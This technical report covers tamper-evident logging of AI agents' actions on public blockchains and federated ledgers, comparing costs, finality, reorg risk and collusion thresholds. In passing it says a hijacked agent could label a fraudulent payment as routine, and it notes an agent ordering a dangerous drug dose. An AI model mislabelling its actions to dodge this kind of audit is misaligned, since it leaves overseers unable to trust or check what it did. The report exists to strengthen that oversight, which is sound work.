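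The layer-2 network was 3,000 times cheaper than Ethereum under the paper's assumptions and is now at most about 12 times cheaper. Anchoring once an hour costs a company about $84 a year on Ethereum and $7 on Base before the second fee, so the choice of network has little effect on its budget. Anchoring every minute raises those yearly costs to about $5,060 and $410.

Low fees may not last. If gas returned to 30 gwei at the November ether price, the 1,000 anchors would cost $4,660. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making batches larger when fees rise, which would save money but lengthen the exposure window.

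A planned Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam will also change the gas charged for creating and accessing stored data, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). CoinGape's *Ethereum Retains Glamsterdam Gas Fee Changes, Sets December 15 for Final Test* reports that developers have kept the higher storage charges and set a final test for 15 December, with activation expected in January. Anchors write new data to storage, so they will probably need more gas.

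A simpler contract could offset some of the increase. The contract that Sie and colleagues tested stores only a root and used 45,507 gas per anchor, about half as much as the Flight Recorder's. Much of the difference is probably because the Flight Recorder's contract also stores the other details and the pointer to the previous anchor, which the formula for *R_t* makes largely redundant.

### When the window grows

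A fixed batch size works badly for an agent that acts rarely. If company A's purchasing agent produces 20 records a day, a batch of 100 takes five days to fill, and the company could still rewrite Monday's payment record on Thursday. A better rule is to close a batch after 100 records or five minutes, whichever comes first. The ledger then adds its own delay. Base adds a block every 200 milliseconds and Ethereum every 12 seconds, but an entry takes longer to become final, meaning that the ledger can no longer reverse it.

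The ledger can also stop. Base produced no blocks for about two hours one Thursday in 2026 after an invalid block disrupted its consensus, according to CoinTurk's *Base ağında iki saatlik durma yaşandı! Yükseltme öncesi neler oldu?*. An agent taking one action per second would have accumulated about 7,200 unanchored records. The Flight Recorder lets the agent keep working during an outage. For dangerous actions, an operator might prefer to pause the agent or send the roots to a second ledger.

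An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose, for example after an embarrassing payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an outsider has to watch whether anchors arrive regularly. If the operator has promised an anchor every five minutes, anyone who looks at the ledger can see a two-hour gap, and the watcher can check whether the network was down at the time.

### What the time of an anchor proves

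An anchor proves a record existed no later than a certain time, as Brömme explains. It doesn't prove when somebody wrote the record or when the action happened. Suppose the payment record is timestamped 10:03 and its root reaches the ledger at 10:05. The auditor knows the record existed by 10:05, but the 10:03 comes from the recorder's clock. If company A invents an approval in December, dates it March and anchors it the same day, every hash will match. The nine-month gap between the record's date and the anchor's date is the only warning, so an auditor should always compare them.

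Company A can also prove that a record was written after a certain time by including the hash of the newest Ethereum block in it. Nobody could have known that hash before the block existed, so the record must be newer than the block. Together with the anchor, this would show that somebody wrote the payment record between, say, 10:02 and 10:05. The bank is the best source for the time of the transfer itself. Block times are only approximate, as *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) notes in its design for a shared timeline of events, so a dispute over a few seconds needs better evidence.

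The order of anchors can also be misleading. If the approving and paying agents anchor their records separately, the payment may appear on the ledger before its approval just because its transaction carried a higher fee. Brömme recommends that a single program number the events and link them before anchoring. The Flight Recorder does this and can also mark events that ran at the same time, so an investigator doesn't mistake their order in the log for cause and effect.

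### Keeping the records behind the hashes

Nobody can recover a lost record from its hash. If company A loses the payment order and has no other copy, the ledger still shows that a batch existed, but not what the agent paid. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* acknowledges that an attacker who blocks access to the stored batches can prevent anyone from reconstructing events, even if every root is intact on the blockchain. The parties therefore have to agree in advance where the records are kept and who may see them.

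To check record 61, an auditor needs the record, the payment order, any salt or decryption key, and the seven helper hashes. If company A has lost record 62 but kept its hash, the proof for record 61 still works. If the company has lost all the batch's records and hashes, it can't prove that any of the 100 records were in the batch. The hashes for one batch take up 3,200 bytes, and 100,000 complete records take up about 51 megabytes, so several parties can easily keep copies. The payment orders, emails and files that the records refer to may need far more space.

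Company A could send the payment record and its 224-byte proof to the bank and company B as soon as the anchor is on the ledger. Company A would then gain nothing in a dispute by losing its own copy. Brömme also suggests a program that regularly rehashes the stored records, compares them with the anchors, and anchors its own reports. This could find a damaged file while somebody still has a good copy.

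The Flight Recorder's checking software returns one of three results: verified, tampered or incomplete. An operator who has altered a record can delete the evidence so that the result is "incomplete" instead of "tampered". An auditor who gets "incomplete" should ask who held the missing file and when they lost it, rather than treat the result as a technical fault.

### Choosing which actions to anchor at once

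Brömme proposes anchoring routine messages in periodic batches and high-impact events immediately or individually. High-impact events include calls to outside tools, permission changes, human approvals, policy exceptions, data transfers and signs of an incident. Brömme argues that anchoring every message would create unnecessary cost, noise and privacy risks. This is a good reason not to give each message its own transaction, but a weak reason to leave routine messages out of a batch, where they use no extra gas and reveal nothing on the ledger. If they were left out, the operator could also change them at any time.

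*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes TrustTrack, a protocol that signs an agent's actions and can commit them to a shared ledger in batches. Li recommends anchoring only selected actions because on-chain audit trails are slow and expensive, but gives no rule for choosing which actions to anchor and reports no measurements.

In TrustTrack, each agent publishes a hash of its policy before it starts work. If company A anchors the rule that a person must approve payments above 1,000 euros, it can't claim after a disputed payment that the limit was 5,000. Each version of the policy needs only one anchor.

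For other actions, a sensible test is whether the action is hard to reverse and whether anyone would gain by changing its record within the next few minutes. The 4,200-euro payment meets both conditions, and an extra anchor on Ethereum costs about one cent. Company A should anchor the finance manager's approval before the agent pays, so that nobody can invent the approval afterwards. The payment then has to wait for at least one block, which is acceptable for an invoice but not for each of the hundreds of files a coding agent may read.

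The easiest way to anchor an urgent record is to close the current batch early. One transaction then covers the approval and everything recorded since the last anchor, including the invoice that the agent read. The gateway should use a fixed list to decide which actions are urgent, because a hijacked agent could label a fraudulent payment as routine.

Anyone can see when company A sends an anchor, so a competitor who knows that the company anchors large payments immediately could count them. Anchoring every minute, whatever the agent has done, would hide when those payments happen.

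## Public blockchains as the ledger

Suppose company A's agent buys data from a supplier it found an hour earlier, and the two companies later disagree about what the agent ordered. No contract between them names an auditor, and neither has reason to trust the other's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain, which anyone may read, write to and help run, for disputes like this. Their argument has three premises:

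- The parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral record-keeper.
- Anyone can check an anchor on a public chain.
- The anchor survives if the operator goes out of business.

If all three hold, company A can anchor its records today and prove them later to a company it hasn't yet dealt with. For internal audits, though, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and they accept that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service.

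### What the parties still have to agree on

The first premise is often false. Companies A and B trade regularly and could name a timestamping service in one sentence of their contract. The premise is more plausible for agents that deal with strangers.

A stranger still has to know which anchors belong to company A. In the Flight Recorder's design, the operator publishes the addresses of its contract and the account that sends the anchors, for example in a signed statement. If that account anchors two different roots for the same batch, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

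This rule works only if the supplier learns the account before the dispute. Otherwise company A could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts, one with an order for 100 files and the other with an order for 1,000, and later reveal whichever account suits it. Both versions would have genuine dates. The agent could prevent this by sending the account's address in its first message to the supplier. The companies would still have to agree in advance to do this, and on who keeps the records.

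The supplier must also accept the chain as evidence afterwards. It could instead accept a timestamp from a well-known authority that it had never agreed to use, but it would then have to trust that organisation not to back-date a hash for a client. No single organisation can back-date a hash on a public chain, and this protection matters more as the sums in dispute grow.

### Checking an anchor without relying on one company

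An auditor who has the record and its inclusion proof also needs a reliable copy of the chain. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, which proposed the first public blockchain, showed that this copy can be small. Each block has an 80-byte header containing a Merkle root of its transactions, and a year of headers takes up 4.2 megabytes. An auditor who has the headers needs only a few hashes to connect company A's transaction to the Merkle root in its block's header. Nakamoto warns that attackers can fool this check for as long as they overpower the network, and expects businesses that receive frequent payments to keep their own full copy of the chain.

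Many auditors would probably instead ask a node provider, a company that runs copies of blockchains and answers queries about them. They would then have to trust a single company again, but asking two unrelated providers costs little and removes most of the risk.

Anyone can check a public blockchain, but people may not bother. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could put a deposit into a smart contract, which would pay it to whoever proves a fraud, but they have not built this. Without such a reward, a missing anchor may go unnoticed for a year, and by then the operator can more easily blame a forgotten technical fault.

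### The network may close before the dispute

An anchor outlasts the operator only if the network does too. In a forum post, Polygon (2025) gave twelve months' notice that it would close Polygon zkEVM, a layer-2 network, citing technical delays, declining activity and too little difference from its rivals. On 3 July 2026, Polygon switched off the network's sequencer, the program that orders transactions, and the network stopped producing blocks. The node provider Alchemy had ended its support two days earlier, according to its *Polygon zkEVM Deprecation Notice*.

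Closing a network doesn't change its old blocks, but somebody has to keep a readable copy. Polygon runs a service that lets former users recover money. The service uses public read-only access to the old network, and Polygon will retire it after 31 December 2027. An auditor in 2028 may have to find a private archive or reconstruct the anchor from data that the network published on Ethereum. Either could be difficult for a small company.

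Company A could move its log within twelve months by publishing its newest chained root on Ethereum. Because that root depends on all the earlier ones, a single transaction would cover the whole log. This would preserve the content but not the original dates. If the company moved a March 2025 record in June 2026, the new transaction would prove only that the record existed by June 2026. To prove the earlier date, company A would also have to save the original transaction and the evidence connecting that transaction to Ethereum.

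A simple precaution is to anchor frequently on a cheap layer-2 network and once a day on Ethereum itself. At November's fees, the daily Ethereum anchors would cost about $3.50 a year.

### How proof of work protects an old entry

Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide which blocks to accept. A participant called a miner collects new transactions into a block, adds the hash of the previous block, and tries one number after another until the hash of the new block begins with enough zeros. Finding the number takes enormous computing power, but anyone can check it by computing one hash. Other miners accept the block by building on it. If there are two versions of the chain, miners follow the one that took the most work to produce.

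To remove an anchor, an attacker has to redo the block that contains it and every later block, then overtake the honest miners. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* = 1 − *q* the honest miners' share. The chance that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. For an attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind, this is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000.

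The real risk is higher, because the attacker can secretly build a rival chain while the honest miners are adding the six blocks. Nakamoto allowed for this head start and calculated a chance of 0.024%. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, found that this figure is too low. Nakamoto assumed that honest miners always take the average time to find their blocks, but sometimes they are slow by chance, which gives the attacker longer to work. The correct formula is:

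*P*(*z*) = 1 − Σ (*p^z q^k* − *q^z p^k*) · C(*k* + *z* − 1, *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *z* − 1

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For one block and a 10% attacker, the sum has a single term, 0.9 − 0.1, so the chance is 20%. For six blocks it is 0.059%, or about one in 1,700.

| Blocks | Average time on Bitcoin | 10% attacker, Nakamoto | 10% attacker, corrected | 30% attacker, corrected |
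|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 20.5% | 20.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1.3% | 1.7% | 33% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 0.024% | 0.059% | 16% |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 6.5% |

The common advice to wait for six blocks assumes a fairly weak attacker. To bring the chance of a successful rewrite below 0.1%, an auditor would have to wait for 32 blocks if the attacker has 30% of the mining power, and for 539 blocks, or almost four days, if the attacker has 45%. An attacker with half the mining power or more will always succeed eventually.

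The attacker can replace their own transactions, but can't forge another person's without that person's keys. An operator could use the attack to swap an embarrassing root for a new one, because the anchor is the operator's own transaction. On Bitcoin, the attack would make no sense for company A, which would need a tenth of the network's computing power for a one-in-1,700 chance of changing one hash. The supplier could also expose the swap if it had saved the first root.

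Short reversals happen without an attack. On 23 March 2026, competing miners found blocks at almost the same time and Bitcoin split into two chains. U.Today's *Bitcoin Network Experiences Rare Two-Block Reorg, What Does It Mean?* reports that the mining group Foundry USA extended its chain fastest, so the network discarded two of its competitors' blocks. The transactions in those blocks went back into the queue for confirmation, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Schock*. An anchor among them would normally have reappeared in a later block, with a later date. In the meantime, a dishonest operator could have tried to submit a different root in its place, so an auditor shouldn't rely on an anchor until more than one or two blocks have been added after it.

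Smaller chains are much easier to overpower. In August 2020, attackers who controlled most of the computing power on Ethereum Classic, a small proof-of-work chain, replaced thousands of blocks on three occasions. An operator who had waited for six blocks, or even six hundred, could still have lost an anchor. A hash on such a chain is weaker evidence than the same hash on Bitcoin, even though the two look alike in an auditor's file.

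### How Ethereum makes an entry final

Ethereum uses proof of stake, which relies on votes instead of computing power. Participants called validators deposit ether as a stake, then propose blocks and vote on them. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make a 6.4-minute epoch. A block becomes final once validators with at least two thirds of the stake have supported it in two rounds of voting. The first round establishes that enough validators have seen the block, and the second establishes that enough of them know the others have seen it.

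The two rounds take two epochs, or 12.8 minutes. *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality* gives the average wait as 16 minutes, because a transaction typically arrives halfway through an epoch.

The deposits make it expensive to reverse a final block. Suppose validators have staked 100 units of ether in total, and two conflicting blocks each receive votes backed by 67 units. The votes add up to 134, so validators with at least 34 units must have voted for both. Their signatures prove it, and the protocol can destroy their deposits. To rewrite a final anchor, a company would need help from validators with a third of all staked ether, who would risk losing more than any invoice dispute could justify.

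Ethereum's developers want faster finality but have not yet introduced it. *Upgrading Finality 2* (Edgington, July 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people and organisations that depend on finality or help provide it, and concludes that finality within a few tens of seconds would be a useful target. A single round of voting could roughly halve the wait, but might allow dishonest validators to break the guarantee with a fifth or a sixth of the stake instead of a third. Few interviewees wanted to accept that. *Strawmap*, a draft roadmap, aims to reduce the wait to seconds over a period of years.

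The time an anchor takes to become final matters when an action has to wait for it. If the bank requires final proof of the finance manager's approval before it pays 4,200 euros, the agent waits about 16 minutes instead of 12 seconds. A wait that long would be too slow for an agent that trades shares. For a dispute next year, it hardly matters whether the anchor took 16 seconds or 16 minutes to become final.

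Brömme recommends dating an anchor from when the ledger has included it and, where the ledger offers finality, made it final. An anchor in a block from 10:05 would then count from about 10:21, when the block becomes final. This rule is sensible for deciding on the day whether to release a payment. For a later audit it seems stricter than necessary, because the block's 10:05 timestamp is final once the block is.

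### When validators reverse or stop the ledger

Finality depends on validators refusing to rewrite history. After an attacker stole funds on Cronos, a chain backed by the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, the chain's validators agreed to undo the theft by discarding 11,000 blocks. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) reports that this erased nearly two hours of transactions from 30 August 2026.

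Any anchors from those two hours would also have disappeared. The operator could have resubmitted them with later dates, and a dishonest operator could have changed the records first. The only evidence against it would then have been a copy of the old root saved by someone else. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not have been rewound in the same way. The risk is presumably greatest on chains where a small group of validators can quickly agree on a rewind, and an operator that belongs to such a group should not anchor its logs there.

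Ethereum has had milder failures. *Mainnet postmortems*, from the developers of Prysm, a program that many validators run, describes two days in May 2023 when software faults kept so many validators from voting that blocks stopped becoming final. The first lapse lasted about 26 minutes (four epochs) and the second about 58 minutes (nine epochs). Participation fell to 31% on the second day. The network kept adding blocks throughout, although many were missing, and recovered both times without intervention.

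On 4 December 2025, another fault disabled nearly all validators running Prysm. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell to 75%, not far above the 67% that finality requires. In all three incidents, a new anchor could still enter the chain but might have waited longer for a block or for finality. Edgington notes that blocks added while finality has lapsed lack its guarantees, so a bank that normally releases payments after finality should hold them until finality resumes.

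A more serious fault would be a bug in a program used by more than two thirds of validators, which Prysm's developers warn could finalise an invalid chain. Lighthouse, a competing program, may have been used by over 56% of validators in December 2025. If people later abandoned the invalid chain, an auditor might find that an anchor that had seemed final was missing from the chain everyone used.

Many layer-2 networks have only one sequencer, which is an additional weak point. If it fails, as when Base stopped for two hours in 2026, existing anchors remain valid but new ones have to wait. The sequencer's operator could also refuse anchors from a particular company. Many networks therefore let users bypass the sequencer by submitting a transaction through a contract on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on this route to keep anchoring possible, but Polygon expected its own version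 to be difficult for ordinary users, so Company A should test it before an emergency.

### Keys and tokens

Batching makes anchors cheap, but company A still needs a private key and an account holding ether to send the anchors. If the account runs out of ether, anchoring stops and the exposure window grows until somebody notices. The company also has to buy ether, which has a volatile price, and record it in its books. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 27 November that developers had not set a date for the planned increase in storage charges on the main network.

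A stolen key can do more damage than an empty account. The Flight Recorder's contract files each root under the sender's account and the batch number. A thief with the key could anchor a fake root for the next batch before company A anchors the real one. Because the earlier anchor counts, the company's genuine root would look like an attempt to alter the record. A dishonest company could also anchor two versions and blame a thief. To make a genuine theft easier to believe, company A could report it publicly at once and switch to a reserve account named in advance.

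### What the timing of anchors tells competitors

The anchor hides what an agent did, but the chain shows when each anchor arrived and which account sent it. Suppose a competitor knows that company A anchors after every 100 actions. If anchors arrive at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:25, the agent's pace rose from 5 to 20 actions a minute. If the latest batch is number 730, the agent has recorded about 73,000 actions since the log began. Over a few months, the competitor could learn when the company is busiest, whether a new product increased its orders, and when its agent stopped working.

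Nakamoto compares a public chain to a stock exchange's list of trades, which shows the time and size of each trade but not the parties. To keep the parties unknown, Nakamoto advises using a new key pair for every transaction. But an audit log needs a known account, because an operator with many undisclosed accounts could hide some of its anchors. New key pairs might also fail to hide the operator's identity, since each new account needs ether for fees and a competitor could trace that ether to a common source, as researchers did with the fake reviewers of ERC-8004 agents.

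Anchoring at fixed intervals hides the agent's overall pace as well as large payments. If company A anchors every five minutes, even when the batch is empty, the batch number shows only how much time has passed. When a payment has to wait for an anchored approval, company A can shorten the wait only by shortening the interval, since an early anchor would break the schedule. A fixed schedule can't hide a complete breakdown, because competitors can see the same gap that alerts an auditor to a delayed anchor.

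### What the network checks

Before accepting an anchor, Ethereum's validators check that the sender's signature is valid, that the account can pay the fee, and that the contract's code runs correctly. They do not receive the records behind the root or contact the bank. Company A could anchor 32 random bytes, or the root of a batch containing an invented payment, and every validator would accept it. Adding validators would make the anchor harder to remove but would provide no further evidence that the payment happened.

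Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their recorder to a layer-2 network because both work off-chain and send short commitments to a public chain. But a layer-2 network also has a way to prove or challenge whether it processed its transactions correctly, whereas the recorder's commitments cover only the integrity of its records.

The exception is an action that takes place on the chain itself. If company A's agent pays the data supplier in ether, validators check that the account has enough ether and that its key signed the transfer. An auditor can confirm from the chain that the money moved, but still needs other evidence that the finance manager approved the payment and that the supplier delivered the data.

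## Federated ledgers run by known organisations

Company A's agent deals mostly with organisations the company already knows. Company B has supplied Company A for years, both firms use the same bank, and an insurer covers the agent's mistakes. These organisations could run a ledger together instead of relying on a public blockchain.

A federated ledger, also called a consortium or permissioned ledger, is run jointly by a fixed set of known organisations. Each member keeps its own copy, and a new entry counts only if enough members accept it under a rule they agreed on beforehand. The right to add entries comes from membership rather than from computing power or staked money, as on a public blockchain.

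A database with several readers has no such rule. If company A hosts the database and lets the bank and the insurer read it, company A can still change an entry, and the others will see only the new version. Nightly copies would help them notice the change, but they would have no way to determine whose copy is right.

Federated identity, which is different from a federated ledger, lets organisations recognise each other's users or agents. For example, company B's software might accept a certificate issued to company A's agent. In the system that Nguyen and Husain built, the organisations share only the public keys of the authorities that issue these certificates. Each organisation keeps its own log, so the system has no federated ledger.

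### Agreement despite crashes and cheating

Members need a way to agree on the next entry even when some of their computers fail. A computer may crash and stop answering, or it may cheat, for example by sending one version of an entry to company B and another to the bank. Engineers call the second kind of failure Byzantine.

Raft is a widely used protocol that handles crashes. The computers elect a leader, which numbers new entries and sends them to the others. An entry is settled once a majority, including the leader, has stored it. The leader sends a regular signal to show that it is still running. If the signal stops for a few seconds, another computer asks for votes and becomes leader if a majority supports it.

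Raft needs *n* = 2*f* + 1 computers to survive *f* crashes, because the remaining *f* + 1 still form a majority. Any two majorities share at least one computer, so for each settled entry, at least one computer in the majority that elects a leader has a copy.

But Raft assumes that every working computer follows the rules. A dishonest leader could send the bank the record of the 4,200-euro payment and send the auditor a different entry with the same number. *Hyperledger Fabric v3*, from LF Decentralized Trust, the foundation that hosts the Fabric ledger software, warns that one dishonest computer can make others see transactions in different orders.

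A protocol that survives cheating, known as Byzantine fault tolerant or BFT, needs more members. Suppose up to *f* of *n* members may cheat. They may also stay silent, so the others must be able to decide with *n* − *f* signatures. Two groups of that size have at least this many members in common:

2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f*

If the overlap is larger than *f*, it includes at least one honest member, who will refuse to sign two conflicting entries. This requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*. The smallest group that qualifies has *n* = 3*f* + 1 members and needs 2*f* + 1 signatures for each decision.

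### Seven members and five signatures

Suppose the members are company A, company B, their bank, an insurer, an audit firm, a trade association and a regulator. With seven members, a Byzantine fault-tolerant (BFT) protocol tolerates two dishonest members and needs five signatures to add an entry.

| Situation | Raft, 4 confirmations | BFT, 5 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Two members are absent | Continues | Continues |
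| Three members are absent | Continues | Halts |
| Four members are absent | Halts | Halts |
| One or two members cheat | No protection | Keeps a single history |
| Three members cheat together | No protection | Can produce two histories if the honest members are split |

Requiring signatures from five of the seven members protects against cheating but makes the ledger easier to halt. If three members disconnect, the other four can't approve new records. Old entries remain in everyone's copies, but new records have to wait, and company A can still change them until they are added. Three members could also disconnect on purpose after an accident and claim they were doing maintenance.

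Suppose company A, company B and the trade association collude. They show the bank and the insurer a version with the disputed payment, and the audit firm and the regulator a version without it. Each honest pair signs the version it received. The three conspirators sign both, so each version has five valid signatures.

For this to work, the conspirators must keep the two honest pairs from comparing their versions before signing. Anyone who later compares the two versions will see which three members signed both. Ethereum can destroy the deposits of validators who sign conflicting versions. A federated ledger usually holds no deposits, so punishment depends on the members' contract and the courts.

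Five colluding members can sign a replacement for an old entry by themselves. The other two members' copies would then be the only evidence of the change.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

If company A owns company B and controls the trade association, company A's management can commit the fraud with two histories on its own. A ledger with only four unrelated members would be safer, because at least two separate organisations would have to collude. A contractor could also commit the fraud alone if three members paid it to run their computers and hold their signing keys. An auditor should therefore ask who controls each key before counting the members.

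Legally separate members may still want the same record to disappear. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders a dangerous dose of a drug. The hospital, its insurer and the company that sold the agent might all save money if nobody could prove it. If those three colluded, they would already be too many for a seven-member ledger to tolerate. Other hospitals, a patients' organisation and a medical regulator would have less reason to help hide the record.

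When choosing members, the founders of a ledger can list the likely disputes and count how many members would gain from the same false record in each one. That number should stay below a third of the members. For payments by company A's agent, adding a regulator and a customer probably gives more protection than adding two more banks that also process company A's payments.

Public bodies already run ledgers of this kind for other purposes. The Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Marks One Year Anniversary with New Members* lists networks connected with the European Commission, the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm and Brazil's development bank. A regulator that wanted to help run a ledger for agent records would have precedents.

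### One payment record in Hyperledger Fabric

Hyperledger Fabric is among the most widely used programs for running federated ledgers. Each organisation has one or more peers, which are computers that store the ledger. Separate computers called orderers decide the sequence of entries. Suppose the members have agreed that both company A and the bank must endorse every payment record. The record then goes through three phases:

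1. **Endorsement.** Company A's gateway sends the proposed record to a peer at company A and one at the bank. Each peer runs the agreed smart contract on its own copy of the ledger, without changing the copy, and signs the result.
2. **Ordering.** The gateway sends the record and both endorsements to the orderers, which put it in sequence with other records and pack them into a block.
3. **Validation.** Every member's peers check that the required organisations signed the same result, and that nobody has since changed the data on which it depends. If the record passes, the peers update their copies.

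A record that fails validation stays in the block, marked invalid, so an auditor can see the failed attempt. A refusal in the first phase normally leaves no such trace, because the record never reaches the orderers. If the members want proof that the bank refused to endorse a payment, the contract has to save refusals as separate entries.

The orderers don't check a record's content, according to Hyperledger Fabric's *The Ordering Service*. *Hyperledger Fabric* (2018) separates the rule for endorsing a record from the rule for ordering it, and an auditor needs to know both. If only company A's peer has to endorse a payment, seven honest orderers will preserve whatever company A writes.

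The bank's endorsement may also not show that anyone at the bank looked up the transfer. LF Decentralized Trust's *The Hyperledger Fabric-X Roadmap and the Era of Ultra-Scalability* explains that endorsers in Fabric are all expected to run the same contract in isolation. The bank's signature then shows only that its computer got the same result as company A's. Fabric-X, a redesign of Fabric, lets each party run its own checks with its own data, so a bank could confirm the transfer before endorsing the record.

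Orderers also control who may read the ledger, add records or change its settings. A group that can change the settings could admit three friendly members and then outvote the rest. Fabric records these changes in blocks too, so an auditor can check who belonged to the ledger on the day of the payment and who admitted them.

### Raft or BFT in Fabric

Researchers built BFT ordering for Fabric years before an official release included it. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Ordering Service for the Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain Platform* (Sousa, Bessani and Vukolić, 2017) reported irrevocable entries in half a second with computers on different continents. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* (Barger, Manevich and colleagues, 2021) noted that Fabric still had no BFT option fit for production, and described one, the SmartBFT protocol. SmartBFT became an official option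 in Fabric 3.0, which LF Decentralized Trust (2024) released that September.

Fabric networks can now use either Raft or SmartBFT. Version 3 removed an older option, Kafka, and the single-computer option, Solo, is only for testing. Fabric's documentation still describes Raft as the usual choice for production. LF Decentralized Trust's *Fabric & Fabric-X Annual Report*, published in 2026, lists version 2.5 as the long-term support release. That version predates SmartBFT, so many existing Fabric ledgers probably have no protection against a cheating orderer.

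Under Raft, Fabric ledgers are protected against forks and reversed transactions only if every organisation that runs an orderer is honest. The documentation states both guarantees without this condition. A cheating orderer can't forge the bank's endorsement without the bank's key, but it could leave a record out of the blocks it sends to one member. That may be enough for a dishonest operator to hide an agent's action from that member.

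The protocols also differ in how they handle a leader that ignores a record. Suppose company A runs the leading orderer and company B submits a record that would embarrass A. Under Raft, the leader could drop the record. Under SmartBFT, B's software sends it to all the orderers, and they replace the leader if it keeps ignoring the record.

Even an honest Raft leader can lose a record by crashing just after it has confirmed receipt. Company A's gateway should therefore wait until a peer reports that the record is in the ledger, and resubmit the record if no report arrives. If an agent pays as soon as it has the orderer's receipt, the payment may have no record.

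SmartBFT is a better choice than Raft for an audit trail among organisations that might sue each other, but it is newer and needs more computers. An update in May 2025 fixed a fault that could make it freeze. LF Decentralized Trust recommends at least five orderers for Raft and seven for SmartBFT, so that the ledger can keep running if one orderer fails while another is down for maintenance.

Speed should rarely be the deciding factor. *What Blocks My Blockchain's Throughput?* (Papageorgiou, Börtzler et al., 2024) reports that Fabric 2.0, with four organisations, eight peers and four Raft orderers, kept up with about 1,600 transactions per second. The bottleneck was validation, not ordering. SmartBFT has reached 2,000 transactions per second with four orderers, although on a different setup. If each transaction contained the Merkle root of 100 agent records, 1,600 transactions per second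 would cover 160,000 actions per second.

Fabric-X handled more than 100,000 transactions per second in its developers' tests, with a delay of under two seconds. They designed it for digital currencies and securities, and few agent logs would need that speed. Its first full version was available by June 2026, according to LF Decentralized Trust (2026). Two features planned for late 2026 matter more to auditors. One finds entries that differ between members' copies of the ledger. The other removes old data to save space, so members should agree on an archive for agent records before anyone switches it on.

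### Hedera, a public ledger with selected operators

Anyone may use and read Hedera, but only selected organisations run it. Hedera (2025) calls this a permissioned model and contrasts it with public networks that depend on anonymous validators. The governing body, Hedera Council, has 31 members from 11 industries, and only they run the network's computers, approve software updates and vote. Ordinary members serve at most two consecutive three-year terms.

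The Hedera Council is a company registered in Delaware, with room for 39 members. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Swirlds, which first developed the technology, has a permanent seat, and its subsidiary Hashgraph provides essential services under contract, according to the council.

If all 31 computers had equal weight, the network could tolerate ten malicious ones, because 31 = 3 × 10 + 1. In practice, each computer's weight depends on how many of Hedera's coins are staked to it, and the council controls a large treasury of those coins. Hedera Council's *Meeting Minutes* show that in May 2026 the members removed some temporary computers and moved the treasury's stakes to the permanent ones.

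Software updates are another way to change the ledger. Sixteen council members form a majority and could approve new software for every computer, unless the council's rules require more votes for that update. Hedera publishes its code and the minutes of council meetings, which would make a harmful update hard to hide.

FedEx, whose application the council approved in February 2026, describes this governance as "collusion-resistant" in a press release. That seems fair for a dispute over company A's invoice, because a delivery firm, a stock exchange and a university have little reason to hide the same payment. It is less convincing for a dispute involving Hashgraph, since all the members depend on its work.

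### Agent logs on these ledgers so far

The clearest example of agent logging on Hedera is a product from the consulting firm Accenture and EQTY Lab, a company that builds verification tools for AI. Their software uses protected hardware to sign records of agents' actions, then sends the records to a Hedera service that orders and timestamps messages. Hedera (2025) reports a demonstration in Washington that included a training exercise for government staff on emergencies and cyberattacks, but names no government that uses the product in its daily work.

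In May 2026, the council approved Accenture as a member. A customer could therefore dispute a log that Accenture helped to build while Accenture also helps to run the ledger. With one vote out of 31, Accenture has little power over the entries, but an auditor should note that it has both roles.

Other examples are smaller or record something else. Chainlink, a blockchain company, lists a hackathon prototype that writes agent verifications and completed instructions to Hedera. Prove AI describes a food inspection company that stores an AI system's anonymised contamination reports on Hedera, but these aren't records of an agent's tool calls.

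Fabric has users who need tamper-evident records. According to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members*, a national hotline in Brazil for women who have suffered violence uses it to protect their complaints. The Fabric project keeps no list of adopters, so it is hard to tell how many networks exist or what they record. The public evidence for agent logs on Fabric comes mainly from experiments.

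### An experiment with Fabric between agents and tools

In *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025) used Fabric to approve actions before agents carried them out. In simulated services, the agents adjusted traffic signals, reordered stock and raised health alerts. Before each action, an agent submitted a proposal and a hash of the data behind it. A smart contract checked whether the agent was on an approved list and whether the action stayed within safety limits. The action went ahead only if the contract approved it, and the system then recorded a hash of the outcome.

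| | Without Fabric | With Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision, 50 trials | 1.42 s | 1.82 s |
| Transactions per second | About 55 | About 45 |
| Unsafe actions blocked | 0 | 14 |

Jan and colleagues conclude that blockchain validation can prevent dangerous actions, but they compared their Fabric system with one that had no safety check and carried out every action. An ordinary gateway applying the same two rules would presumably have blocked the same 14 actions without the ledger's extra 0.4 seconds.

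A ledger could still help by preventing one organisation from secretly relaxing the rules, but the experiment didn't test this. The network had three peers and a single ordering service, and the paper doesn't mention whether different organisations ran them. Nobody tried to change a rule, rewrite an entry or send an action straight to a tool. A better test would put the same rules in a gateway and on a ledger, then have one organisation try to cheat.

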